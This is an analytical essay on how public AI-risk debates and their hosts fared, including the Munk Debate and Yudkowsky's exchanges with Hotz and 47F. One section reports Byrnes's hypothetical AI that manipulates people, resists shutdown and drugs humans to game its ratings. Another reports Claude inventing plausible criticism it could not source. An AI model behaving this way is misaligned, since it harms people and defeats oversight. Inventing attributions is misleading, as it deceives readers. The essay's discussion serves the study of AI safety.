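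An AI might get round part of this by sending a simple, readable program to negotiate for it while keeping its own workings private. The others would then need some reason to believe that it would honour the deal, which may be just as hard. Hotz and Yudkowsky might have had a good hour-long argument about this, but they had only about three minutes between Hotz's announcement and Patel's question.

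The post also improves on an exchange that went badly in the debate. At 1:02:30 Hotz had said that designing diamond nanobots was a hard search problem. Yudkowsky kept asking why, and Hotz kept saying that it couldn't be done. In the post, Hotz argues that since people accept that a superintelligence couldn't crack a modern encryption key by searching for it, they should expect many other searches to stay very hard too. Yudkowsky could have replied that ciphers, unlike problems in nature, are designed to make the search hopeless, which would have moved the discussion forward for both of them.

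Hotz also returned to timing, this time with figures. He estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is a billion trillion calculations a second) and that all human brains together had 160,000. Closing that gap would take about 16 doublings, or 64 years at his rate of one doubling every four years. He welcomed the prospect of an economy that doubled every two years, but he didn't return to Patel's question.

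### Two explanations for the wandering

Mowshowitz blamed the speakers' familiar material. He wrote that discussions like this one tend to meander around 10 to 20 metaphors and talking points, repeated with variations, each worth hearing once. Yudkowsky has a standard response to most challenges and is good at picking the right one. Hotz knew those responses and had prepared for them, so their exchanges were often predictable to both. Hotz would then change the subject, sometimes when Yudkowsky's reply wasn't fully convincing and Mowshowitz wanted him to press it. Mowshowitz thought a good conversation with Yudkowsky had to get past the standard replies or avoid them.

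Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, blamed the lack of procedure. He argued that debaters should find a disagreement, state their positions on it, listen to the rebuttal, and decide whether they have settled the matter before continuing or moving on. Instead, he wrote, they produce "39 different versions" of the second step. He compared it to watching an old martial arts film after getting used to real fights, and wondering why nobody just lands a punch. He found Yudkowsky's case easy to summarise but had to stop and work out Hotz's, and he thought this was why Hotz lost.

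The notes support Miessler's point about cooperation. At 28 minutes, just after Yudkowsky had introduced his suns and planets, Hotz first asked why AIs would side with each other against humans. The subject came up again at about 47 to 50 minutes and at 1 hour 22 minutes. If the debaters had stayed on it the first time, they would have had an hour to reach the objection that Patel raised three minutes before the end.

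But staying on a subject isn't enough. Hotz and Yudkowsky stayed on the nanobots, and that didn't help, partly because Hotz had nothing new to add and partly because Yudkowsky had already said that his case didn't depend on them. Miessler's example of a better debate begins with the claim that we have time and the reply that we don't. On Yudkowsky's account, he and Hotz could have followed all five steps on that point, reached full agreement, and still disagreed about whether AI would kill everyone. The procedure needs one more step near the beginning, asking each side what it would conclude if it were wrong about the point in dispute. Yudkowsky did in effect answer that question about foom several times, but Hotz never treated it as an answer.

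Mowshowitz's complaint applies less well to the debate with Leahy. Hotz and Leahy repeated themselves less, perhaps because Leahy had no famous replies for Hotz to prepare against. They also conceded more, but they discussed the topics in an unhelpful order.

### Whether more time would have helped

Mowshowitz thought the debate with Yudkowsky went quite well for about the first half and then went "increasingly off the rails". He attributed this partly to Hotz reaching questions he hadn't had a chance to think about, especially cooperation, so another hour would probably have gone like the second half. Hotz mainly needed time to think, and he got some overnight. A second session a week later, starting from his post and Patel's question, might have achieved more than extending the first to three hours.

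An extra half hour looks more useful with Leahy. They were getting on well, Hotz had just made a concession on power-seeking, and they stopped at a disagreement they both recognised. Discussing Leahy's technical point first would have given them the same extra time without lengthening the debate.

Hotz and his opponents reached these late disagreements 84 and 86 minutes into the two debates, with more than nine-tenths of the time gone. The speakers in the longer MLST exchanges and in Yudkowsky's interview with Patel also got to their main question late. Speakers may turn to what matters most when they can see the end coming, however long the conversation. Five conversations are too few to be sure, and the times come from different kinds of notes. If so, a long recording gives people more time to discuss the main question once they reach it, but doesn't by itself make them reach it sooner.

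## What hosts and moderators changed

If speakers leave the main question until the end, the host is best placed to get them to it sooner, but most hosts in these debates held back.

A host can choose the question, divide the time, clarify a term, return to a point a speaker dodged, supply an objection nobody has raised, and end a topic. Dividing the time takes no special knowledge, but the host has to follow the argument closely to notice a dodge and know the subject to think of a missing objection.

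### Six jobs, case by case

Hotz and Yudkowsky never settled which question about timing they were debating. Liron Shapira avoided that problem in Berkeley in June 2026 by announcing the claim "Godlike ASI is coming soon" and asking people to change his view, so his first challenger knew what to attack. But Shapira was also one of the debaters, which let him choose the claim he would defend, and someone who thought superintelligence was near but harmless had no reason to dispute that claim.

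At the Munk debate in Toronto, equal turns protected Melanie Mitchell, who was alone in her view, but only during the timed portions. A commenter on *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, recalled that Max Tegmark and Mitchell had interrupted the other speakers several times.

In Toronto, Rudyard Griffiths also clarified one term by reading out a definition of existential risk, but he did not define "poses."

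Patel let Hotz avoid at least one point in his debate with Yudkowsky. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, written by a viewer, agrees with Hotz that timing matters but notes that he never addressed Yudkowsky's point that nobody can predict the timing. Hotz argued instead that because the date was unknown, it must be many decades off. A host could have quickly pointed out that not knowing a date is no reason to think it is late.

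In his 2023 interview with Yudkowsky for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel raised the objections himself because there was no opponent to do so. He wrote in his notes that he had spent four hours trying to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone. The two men spent more than an hour on the main objections.

In Toronto, Mitchell complained that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. A reader of Byrnes's analysis wished someone had asked her which policies against extinction would get in the way of policies against those harms. Her answer would have given the two sides a concrete disagreement about what to do, or made her complaint look weaker if she couldn't name any.

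In Berkeley, the audience decided when to end a topic. Each challenger could go on until half the audience raised their flags, and then Shapira's producer called up the next one. This kept stubborn challengers from holding the floor, but an audience can also lose patience with a good argument. Nathan Young, an event organiser who has tried several debate formats, thinks voters in this one, known as "Surrounded" after an online series, often remove good debaters because they disagree with them. Many people at the Berkeley event probably shared Shapira's worries, so sceptics were most at risk of being voted off.

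### Griffiths in Toronto

Griffiths seems to have been fair. Von Wendt called the debate "very professionally moderated" and thought that Griffiths, if anything, leaned towards the motion. Von Wendt also favoured the motion and went into the recording asking whether bias explained the result, so he had good reason to notice a host working against his side.

Byrnes, who also favoured the motion, complained instead that Griffiths had joined all four debaters in changing the subject in two ways.

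One problem was that the debate drifted into arguments about when dangerous AI would arrive and whether large language models would lead to it, though the motion mentions neither. On timing, Byrnes gave the analogy of astronomers finding a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, which everyone would call an existential threat despite the date.

The other was a slide into policy. Byrnes thought the speakers and the moderator kept moving between whether a risk exists and what to do about it, without seeming to notice. People often hear "this is a big problem" as "the government should ban it". Byrnes thinks alcoholism is a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back. He also thought AI was a very big risk but was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs. Someone in the hall who disliked regulation could easily have voted against the motion for that reason alone.

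The complaint about policy seems right. Griffiths could have used the motion, which was about risk, to bring the speakers back from drug regulation. It is harder to fault him over timing, because much of Mitchell's case was that the dangerous kind of AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future, and ruling the subject out would have removed much of her argument. But he could have asked her how many years "foreseeable" covered, since, as Byrnes noticed, she never gave a number.

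Griffiths was well prepared to ask harder questions. In the interviews that The Hub published, LeCun had already admitted to him that the safety design was untested. Griffiths could have quoted that admission when Tegmark asked LeCun for a plan. Byrnes later named LeCun's confidence in the design as probably the biggest reason he and LeCun disagreed.

Griffiths may have held back for good reasons. He had four speakers and forty minutes, and a pointed question to one side can look like support for the other. But because he kept to the role of chairman, he didn't ask the best question of the evening, which he had written in his notes.

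### The hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk

Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar had no such reputation for neutrality to protect, since they talk about AI in public for much of their working lives. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Munk Debate on AI (Commentary)*, Scarfe called the Munk panelists' arguments largely speculative. Duggar has also been a guest on Doom Debates, according to Shapira, in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*

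As hosts they intervened very little, and there is no sign that Scarfe used his interventions to help the side he agreed with. In the debate between Hotz and Leahy, he apparently ended the detour into politics while Leahy's technical argument about controlling superintelligence was still unanswered. This gave Leahy a better chance to make the case for existential risk, which Scarfe himself criticizes.

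He waited 17 minutes, though, and acted only after a viewer prompted him. The debate between Leahy and Verdon needed a host even more. Leahy objected when Verdon switched between mild and strong claims, but an objection from an opponent sounds like a debating tactic. A host could have stopped Verdon at the first switch and asked which claim he wanted to defend.

It is less clear that Yudkowsky and Wolfram needed a host. A host might have asked Wolfram in the first half hour whether it would be bad if everyone died. But hosts can't always tell which detours will be useful, and one who was impatient with talk of quarks might also have cut off the discussion of purposes and mechanisms, which Wolfram needed to reach his question about arbitrary goals.

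### Nathan Young's trials

Young has tried to find out what a better host would do. He ran his trials at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest, conferences that attract many people interested in AI or forecasting. He started from the theory that debates go badly because debaters have to think about how they look to the audience, which stops them from admitting where they are wrong.

At The Curve he tried to protect the debaters' standing. He moderated two debates more firmly than hosts usually do and gave each debater blocks of time to control the discussion. In one debate, Daniel Kokotajlo faced Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the world much more slowly. In the other, Dean Ball faced Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on liability for AI harms.

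Young thought the debates between Kokotajlo and Kapoor and between Ball and Weil were okay but not great, and that each took a long time to get to what felt like the real disagreement. As he remembers it, Ball and Weil told him that they hadn't really understood each other's positions beforehand. They also weren't very interested in being moderated, and Young felt that as a result Ball spent much more of the time defending his position than Weil did, though Ball seemed not to mind.

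Next, Young tried moving the status to somebody else. In the "courtly" debates at LessOnline, which he planned with Ray Rafiq, a king or queen set the topic, two knights argued about it and a fool asked questions, all in about ten minutes. Young thought the knights were much less attached to their own positions than people in other quick debates, and he considered the idea a partial success. He also admits that it was in many ways a role-playing game. People playing a knight may concede a point more easily, but it is hard to know afterwards whether they meant it.

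Young's favourite session had one questioner, Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessOnline. Habryka wanted to hold a discussion about the future of the Democratic Party, and Young suggested that the panel answer whatever Habryka wanted to know. Habryka decided who spoke and whether the audience could ask anything, and Young acted as a second moderator who guarded Habryka's time and attention. Young said that this "felt really good". Panelists answered the questions, and Habryka could put a subject aside when a better one came up. Young contrasts this with panels where people fear losing, or politely take turns, and end up discussing something that interests nobody.

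A discussion of China between the physicist Steve Hsu and the economics writer Noah Smith went less well. Young thought it was lively at times, but he wanted someone who would argue harder for American values and pin Hsu down on specific facts. Smith had said he was no expert on China, which Young thought too modest. He guessed that Smith knew more about it than almost everyone there, so the discussion probably lacked persistence more than knowledge.

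Young's current theory is that the questioner matters most, and that the best ones know the subject and make people answer difficult questions. His model is Patel, who knows enough about AI to press a guest about a particular data centre in Saudi Arabia. For future events, Young is thinking of finding the questioner first and choosing the panelists afterwards.

Young has wondered how a questioner could tell when a room is losing interest. Another attendee, Duncan Haldane, built a device that let people turn a knob to show a green light on their heads if they were interested and a red one if they were bored. Young would rather give the devices to a few people whose taste he trusts than to the whole audience.

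These are one organiser's impressions of his own events. He did not collect ratings or run the same debate twice with different hosts, and he says he is unsure what a great debate would look like. The session he liked best was not about AI. Habryka runs the organisation that put on the conference, and people there respect his thinking, so the panel may have given him clearer answers than a stranger would have got by asking the same questions.

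Comparing two events that Patel hosted is a slightly better test, because his knowledge of AI can't have changed much between them. He was persistent when he interviewed Yudkowsky in spring 2023, but mostly silent when he moderated Yudkowsky's debate with Hotz that August, which reached its best questions only near the end. Hotz also made the debate harder to steer, so Patel's hosting doesn't explain the whole difference.

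### The $10,000 debate

In spring 2026 an anonymous Twitter user, who described himself as the director of an AI lab, offered $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky. People shortened his username, a long string of letters and digits, to 47F. Shapira (2026) explained in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, a livestream on 1 May, that the money was already in escrow and Yudkowsky would receive it if he turned up. As Shapira understood it, Yudkowsky didn't need the money but thought challengers should have some way to show they were serious.

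Shapira said both sides had accepted him as host. They were to record the following Monday, and he would post the result on his personal YouTube channel, not on Doom Debates. Some later accounts wrongly call it a Doom Debates episode. The terms he described covered the payment, the date and the host, but not a debate question.

47F reportedly opened by announcing that he forfeited and the debate was over. He then continued for most of an hour. He asked Yudkowsky to disavow violence against AI researchers, which Yudkowsky did several times, and he told the audience to ask their own chatbots who disagreed with Yudkowsky and why. Shapira stepped in mainly to enforce turns.

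The host's notes support the broad picture but don't mention a forfeit. *Doom Debates!* (Shapira, 2026) lists a post-mortem from 8 May with chapters called "Liron's Jerry Springer Moment" and "47F's Anti-Disparagement Legal Theory". A third quotes a YouTube viewer's verdict, "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged".

Listeners agreed that it was hardly a debate. *Please be serious*, a LessWrong post asking Yudkowsky to stop making public appearances, describes the challenger interrupting, yelling and swearing. One commenter there summed it up as a man who "pays to rant at an audience". A listener who commented on the blog defenderofthebasic thought 47F had arranged the payment so that he could later restrict what Yudkowsky said about AI on grounds of "trade libel". That would mean he never planned to argue about whether AI was dangerous.

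Hands-off hosting works when both speakers want to have the argument. Hotz and Leahy did, and they made progress with very little help. 47F apparently did not want to, and enforcing turns only gave him uninterrupted time to complain.

Shapira could have been a more active host. 47F argued that the future is unpredictable, so Yudkowsky should not make confident predictions. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers, but anyone can predict that a particular ticket will lose. They disagreed about whether human survival is like one ticket among millions winning or much more likely, and Shapira could have kept both men on that question. He could also have asked 47F to name one of Yudkowsky's critics and make that critic's argument himself, without sending the audience to a chatbot. These steps might not have worked with someone who had already declared the debate over.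 Agreeing on a question before the money went into escrow would probably have done more.

### Hosts who take a side

Shapira had a good reason to hold back, though. He openly agrees with Yudkowsky, so if he had pressed 47F hard, 47F could have said that he was debating two people. Shapira says he has been reading Yudkowsky for 20 years. His show's stated mission is to lower "P(Doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and it promises analysis from a viewpoint concerned about extinction. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*, he puts his own figure at 50% by 2040.

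The case against such hosts also includes their control over whom to invite and what to publish. Donations from viewers pay for almost all of Shapira's show, and one viewer gave $150,000 of the roughly $200,000 it had received. A donor like that presumably expects Shapira to keep worrying about extinction on the show. 47F predicted before the recording that Shapira would refuse to post it. Shapira thought this ridiculous, and the video was published, but he also said on the livestream that he had once dropped a debate because nobody would care to watch it. On the same stream, three days before the recording, he spent about eight minutes guessing at 47F's identity, partly with a chatbot's help, until viewers objected. He was joking for much of it, but few debaters would want a host to do this.

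A host who believes something has usually thought about it and knows where opponents tend to disagree. Shapira's debate with an accelerationist known as lumpenspace, who gives humanity a 30% chance of being superseded by superintelligence and doesn't mind that prospect, lasted an hour. According to the chapter list in Shapira's episode notes, they reached "Our Core Disagreement" within the first eight and a half minutes. They disagreed about whether a very intelligent system could have just any goal. The long conversations on Machine Learning Street Talk took more than two and a half hours to reach their main question.

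A host who quickly names the core disagreement himself may pick the one he is best at arguing about, and lumpenspace's calm about being replaced suggests that values mattered at least as much. Shapira's listing for one of his April 2026 episodes offers some evidence that he tries to be fair to the other side. It includes a chapter called "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test", meaning that he stated his guest's position well enough to satisfy a believer. This is only modest evidence because he chose the title himself.

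An inactive host also biases a debate, because the advantage goes to whoever talks loudest, as 47F did, or whoever has rehearsed most. With Patel mostly silent, some of Yudkowsky's standard replies to Hotz went unchallenged.

The number of guests probably matters more than whether the host has opinions. In an interview, a host who disagrees with the guest makes the sides even. Patel doubted that doom was likely, so Yudkowsky had objections to answer for four hours. In a debate between two guests, a host who takes a side makes it two against one. Shapira could be good at interviewing a guest he disagrees with and still be the wrong person to moderate a debate between Yudkowsky and an opponent.

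Nobody has measured how much a host's opinion changes what an audience thinks. If Griffiths did lean towards the motion in Toronto, the motion still lost a little support, though the vote was too unreliable to prove anything. A host's opinion is easier to allow for when listeners know it. Shapira gives his as a percentage, whereas von Wendt had to guess Griffiths's from how he ran the evening.

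## What written analyses found that the recordings did not contain

Unlike hosts, who have to judge an argument as it happens, people who write about a debate afterwards can replay a sentence, look up what the speaker has published and take a week to think of the right question. Zvi Mowshowitz's notes on Hotz and the reviews of Yudkowsky and Wolfram did some of this for the long exchanges. The Munk Debate is a better test because several people analysed the same 93 minutes and Bengio joined in to correct one of them.

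### A table and its corrections

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt made a table of answers to nine questions on behalf of the four debaters. The table shows a split between LeCun and Mitchell that few people in the hall could have seen without taking careful notes. One row covers the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Nobody named the thesis on stage, but the argument about "dumb superintelligence" depended on it. Von Wendt inferred the four answers from other remarks.

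Half of the row on the probability of catastrophe in von Wendt's table is unreliable, and it is probably the row people are most likely to quote. After Bengio corrected the 10–50% figure, von Wendt changed the cell to the chance of superhuman AI, so the table still has no estimate from Bengio of existential risk. Mitchell's entry, "Negligible", is a guess. Von Wendt later acknowledged that she had refused to give a number and said it was obvious that hers would be tiny. In interviews after the debate, Mitchell accepted that existential risk was possible and ranked it below other problems.

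Bengio also made a smaller correction, saying he had read a few AI safety papers over about a decade but had only recently begun to write about the subject. Von Wendt still credits him and Tegmark with arguing from two decades of alignment research. Von Wendt also thought neither LeCun nor Mitchell seemed very familiar with standard ideas such as the orthogonality thesis. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the other main analysis, disagreed about Mitchell. Under the copy of *Munk AI debate* he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said she definitely knew the thesis, and pointed to her article in Quanta Magazine and a Twitter conversation he had had with her.

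Commenters made mistakes too. One attributed Meg Mitchell's views to Melanie Mitchell, a different researcher, and linked to a video that featured neither of them. Another reader pointed this out in the thread. Written mistakes are probably as common as spoken ones, but readers can see the correction next to the mistake.

Von Wendt also suggested that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look like the moderate, and that Bengio might have done better with someone like Yudkowsky beside him. He called this explanation of the result highly speculative. The three-point swing may also have been chance.

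### Five ways to answer a different question

Byrnes's *Munk AI debate*, published five days after the event, lists five ways the two sides talked past each other. He thought the speakers had drifted into arguing about when dangerous AI would arrive and what governments should do, and he blamed both digressions partly on Griffiths.

On timing, Byrnes criticised his own side most. He thought Bengio had come very close to conceding that nobody need worry unless superhuman AI was less than 20 years away, a view Byrnes strongly rejects. A sceptical reader objected to his comparison with a meteor due in 2123. The reader wrote that people would believe in the meteor because several independent space agencies could publish their calculations, and that nobody with comparable standing can do that for AI. When someone else asked whether he thought the risk from AI was equivalent to a giant meteor,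 Byrnes said he had only meant that "existential threat" doesn't imply "soon". That is a fair defence of his point about the wording, but it doesn't answer the first reader's reasonable objection about the evidence.

Another confusion was over whether to count future safety work when judging the risk. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes, who thought this a minor source of confusion, compared it to fire in a city. An outsider can say that fires rarely spread because the fire department stops them, but the fire chief has to treat the spread of fire as a serious danger every day. In a later comment, Byrnes instead compared LeCun's view to how people think about everyone jumping off a cliff at once. That would cause human extinction, but nobody campaigns against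 it because people behaving normally will never do it. On that reading, LeCun thought ordinary engineering would be enough without a special safety effort, so the two sides disagreed about more than whether to count future safety work.

Byrnes's complaint about tone is the least developed of the five. He thought both sides made real arguments in a way that also created a mood for or against AI, which he considered good for winning and bad for finding the truth. He gives no examples, but the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* contain one. A commenter complained that Tegmark's history of weapons, from sticks to guns to bombs, was the kind of rule of thumb that von Wendt had accused the other side of using. Von Wendt replied that Tegmark hadn't argued from the trend, though he may have used it to prepare the audience. Both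 could be right, since the history could sway the audience without being part of the argument, which is roughly what Byrnes described.

The last confusion was about priorities. Mitchell complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and Byrnes gave three replies. First, by the same logic, talk of any problem distracts from the others, as climate change would from obesity. Second, the problems overlap, since huge models that nobody can inspect make both social media feeds and runaway AI harder to control. Third, the complaint assumes that the risk is tiny, which was the question under debate.

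The third reply is the strongest, but it doesn't show that Mitchell's argument was circular. She had given separate reasons for thinking the danger remote, and if she was right, focusing on it needlessly takes attention from other problems. But her complaint adds little for anyone who doesn't already agree with her about the danger. A reader also objected to Byrnes's first reply, because money and attention are limited and choosing between problems matters. Byrnes accepted that but doubted that Mitchell was making that kind of comparison.

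In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, dated two days after the debate, Bengio (2023) claimed that publicity about extinction was speeding up work on AI regulation, which would help with present harms too. He cited recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak. The debaters could have usefully argued the factual question of whether attention to one danger takes attention from the other or brings more to both.

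### LeCun's assurance, from the stage to the page

Nobody at the Toronto debate examined LeCun's design for a human-level AI that obeys people. Six weeks earlier, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) had worked through the paper in which LeCun describes the design.

LeCun's design includes a part that predicts what will happen next and a "critic" that estimates how well things will go, but the intrinsic cost module matters most for safety. It computes a single number for how uncomfortable the system is at each moment, and the system chooses actions that should keep that number low in the long run. Engineers fix the module in advance and learning can't change it, so what the system tries to do depends on what they put in it. LeCun suggests including pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such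 as pleasure at being near happy people, but he gives no formula.

Byrnes first objects to the selfish drives. If the module makes a low battery unpleasant, the system has a reason to make sure people can't leave it uncharged, perhaps by charming them or by getting to a place where it can recharge itself. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Engineers could leave all three out, but the system may need curiosity to learn anything. Byrnes adds that even a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell gives a system reasons to gain power and stay switched on.

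His second objection is that nobody knows how to write the kind drives. Since the paper has only a few phrases about them, he had to guess at a method:

1. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot.
2. Engineers train a model to predict the ratings and freeze it inside the cost module.
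3. The robot acts to get good ratings.

Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, until they're so delirious that they keep thanking it. That scene would score close to perfect on all five questions. Without claiming the AI would do exactly this, he uses the scene to show that the ratings can go wrong in two places. The model may misjudge scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic may misjudge plans that nobody has tried. A system that searches widely for high-scoring plans will also tend to find the ones that score well by mistake.

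The full argument takes a few thousand words, but the part that would have helped on stage is short. Tegmark could have asked LeCun what his robot would do if it wanted to keep its battery charged and people refused to charge it. LeCun might have said that he would add a stronger drive to obey. Tegmark could then have asked how to write that drive, and the audience would have reached the open problem in perhaps two minutes.

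Byrnes showed that LeCun's paper contains no working safety plan, but he did not show that such a plan is impossible. He expected LeCun to reply that he had meant something else, and invited him to explain what. One reader pointed out that the module would probably work from the system's internal picture of the world and not from raw video. Byrnes thought that might reduce one of the two errors but could also make the rating harder, because people would first have to interpret how the AI represented a scene. The same day, another reader proposed changes to the design in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*. (H-JEPA is a name for the architecture.) Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because humans work in a similar way and are sometimes kind.

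*Munk Debate on AI*, the LessWrong post from October 2025, also makes a case for LeCun, without discussing the cost module. It describes safety as something engineers test and improve at each step from mouse-level AI upwards. Its writer couldn't see why this was reckless, and thought that building AI in steps and checking each one might be the most realistic path. Byrnes's post, published more than two years earlier, contains a partial answer. The errors he fears most appear when a system can invent new technology and so has options that nobody has seen before. A mouse-level system doesn't have those options, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about how its successors will behave. He also worried that researchers might find, and even publish, a recipe for powerful AI before they had one for friendly AI.

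Together, the two posts narrow the disagreement to whether dangerous failures show up while AI systems are still weak enough to fix. That seems a better question than whether AI "poses" a threat, and researchers could at least gather evidence on it.

LeCun's second assurance was that people would not build a system they knew to be unsafe. Bengio replied in the FAQ that people can be greedy, malicious or mistaken, and that they sometimes go ahead despite doubts. His example is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, carried out while some uncertainty remained about whether it would ignite the atmosphere. David Krueger, an AI researcher commenting on von Wendt's post, gave an economic reason. Everyone benefits when a company makes its AI safe, but the company pays the whole cost, so it will do less than it should. A company's owners would also die in a catastrophe, which gives them some reason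 to be careful, but they would bear only a small part of the loss and would keep much of the gain from being first.

### What would change Mitchell's mind

For Mitchell, Byrnes listed four claims that he would try to convince her of:

- Nobody should be 99% sure that AI is more than 30 years away from some ability. Thirty years before the debate, people boasted about home computers with 8 MB of memory.
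- Thirty years is part of the foreseeable future. Climate policy already deals with 2053 and beyond.
- "Common sense" covers both knowing facts and caring about right and wrong, and a mind can have the first without the second. Some sociopaths know perfectly well that murder is wrong.
- A danger can be real before anyone has a tested mathematical model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer every year, the lack of such a model would be no comfort.

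The third is the reply to "dumb superintelligence" that Bengio and Tegmark never clearly made. Two days later, Bengio wrote in the FAQ that even if a very dangerous AI understands what we want, "this doesn't mean that it will do what we want it ...". But in the next sentence he said that a fundamental issue is making sure AI systems understand our intentions, which is the claim Mitchell had attacked. He had also failed to separate understanding our intentions from acting on them during the debate, so the time limit doesn't fully explain the confusion.

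Byrnes was guessing about Mitchell's views, as he was about LeCun's. She gave neither a number of years nor, in von Wendt's account, a probability, so the 99% is his. It isn't clear that she wants a tested mathematical model before she will worry. Since she already knew the orthogonality thesis, she probably knew the argument behind the third claim too. She might accept that some people know without caring, and still doubt that anyone will build a machine like that. Byrnes wrote "Call me naïve" about his assumption that all four speakers meant what they said.

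### Four questions in place of one

Bengio's FAQ begins with a poll that breaks the Munk motion into parts. He asks for the probability of each of four statements, assuming that governments make no relevant change to regulation:

- **A:** within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
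- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The approximate risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If B and C are independent, the middle term is the chance that at least one of them happens. Here is the formula with invented numbers for three people. The last column gives the result if A turns out to be true.

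| Person | A | B | C | D | Risk | Risk once A is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Thinks superhuman AI is far off | 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.4% | 38% |
| Trusts the defences | 50% | 50% | 50% | 99% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The second and third people are rough versions of Mitchell and LeCun. They get the same answer and would both vote against the motion. But news that superhuman AI had become cheap to build would make the second person as worried as the first and barely worry the third more. Asking the audience four questions on their phones would have shown that difference.

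The poll's ten-year limit is a flaw, because someone who is sure that superhuman AI will arrive in 15 years and kill everyone would put A near zero and get a risk near zero. Byrnes had complained that Bengio made short timelines sound necessary for concern, and the poll has the same problem. Bengio's 95% range for superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years, so at least half of it falls outside the poll's limit.

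### Spoken commentary and AI fact-checks

Tim Scarfe and David Foster's commentary for Machine Learning Street Talk ran for 128 minutes, 35 minutes longer than the debate. They called the panel's arguments speculative. That criticism isn't much help, because any claim about machines that don't exist yet is speculative, including the claim that they will be safe. Their complaint that Tegmark had no credible mechanism for extinction was more useful, but no one from his side was there to answer it.

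A sceptic made the same complaint under *Munk AI debate*, asking whether people were supposed to take it on faith that a clever enough AI would find a way to kill everyone. This time someone answered. Byrnes said that in a debate he wouldn't offer a detailed scenario. He would argue that people are heading towards billions or trillions of AIs that can do everything humans can, with robot bodies all over the world and no good way to tell whether they have our interests at heart. He thought extinction should then at least be "on the table". The sceptic called this the most convincing version of the argument but still didn't accept it, arguing that people wouldn't get to billions of AIs without first making them safe enough not to wipe us out.

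That was a real crux, and an opponent had stated it in their own words. It took them a handful of comments.

By 2026 people could also ask an AI to do the analysis. After 47F told the audience of his debate with Yudkowsky to ask their own chatbots, one listener transcribed the recording with speech-to-text software and gave the transcript to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to fact-check and comment on. Three years earlier, the machine-made summary of the Munk Debate had misnamed Yann as John. Claude worked out from context who was speaking, answered the questions 47F had told people to ask, and checked about ten factual claims.

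No host could have done some of this analysis live. 47F had suggested that classical decision theory breaks down under "reflexivity", when a choice, or someone's prediction of it, can change the situation the chooser faces. Claude answered that the problem is real but that Yudkowsky and his institute had worked on it for years. It also separated three claims that 47F kept switching between: that Yudkowsky's rhetoric might lead to violence, that he didn't understand language models, and that nobody can predict the future. It found 47F mostly wrong about a plan, which US officials were still discussing, for the government to approve models before release.

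Elsewhere, Claude filled gaps with guesses. Asked why the writer Nassim Taleb thinks Yudkowsky is an idiot, Claude found no record of Taleb calling him one, then wrote the sort of criticism Taleb might make. It also endorsed Yudkowsky's description of Anthropic's safety tests by citing Anthropic's own figures. The description may well be accurate, but Claude is not an independent judge of it because Anthropic made Claude. Claude concluded that Yudkowsky won easily, which most listeners could tell without the analysis. The debate contained little argument to analyse, so it was a poor test of whether an AI can find the crux of a disagreement.

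### Whose cruxes?

Most of the written analyses of the Munk Debate come from one side, since von Wendt and Byrnes both favoured the motion and Bengio had defended it on stage. Readers seem to have leaned the same way. Byrnes's post had 244 points on LessWrong and 142 on the Effective Altruism Forum, while the October 2025 post, which defended LeCun's approach, had 2. That comparison is a bit unfair, since the later post was short and appeared more than two years after the debate.

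The comments under von Wendt's post show better what sceptics thought. One commenter, who had watched the same debate, thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, regretted that the organisers had invited Tegmark, and accused LessWrong of being an echo chamber. But they had moved towards Bengio, because they already knew and agreed with what LeCun and Mitchell said. They soon noticed many downvotes and offered to continue in private, but von Wendt encouraged them to stay. Several replies in that exchange now read only "canceled".

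A second sceptic, who put the risk at 0.01% at most and felt closest to LeCun, got further. This commenter accepted the orthogonality thesis but thought it proved very little, because it only shows that an AI with terrible goals is possible. Von Wendt agreed that the thesis alone doesn't establish any risk. He used it only to rebut the idea that a clever enough AI would be good because it was clever, and the sceptic agreed with that. That left the question of how likely people are to build a system with bad goals. A third commenter argued that most possible minds may be hostile or strange, but engineers don't pick one at random. Von Wendt replied with Stuart Russell's argument that if you leave something you care about out of the objective, the system may push it to an extreme. The thread didn't settle the question, but the participants understood what they disagreed about.

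A crux proposed without the opponent present is a guess about what that person thinks. LeCun may never have accepted Byrnes's account of him, and Mitchell may think her view rests on something Byrnes didn't list. Careful journalists also misreport what people think. In an essay that August, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio complained that a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said. He also asked how rational colleagues who shared his values could disagree with him so strongly, and he called for more humility.

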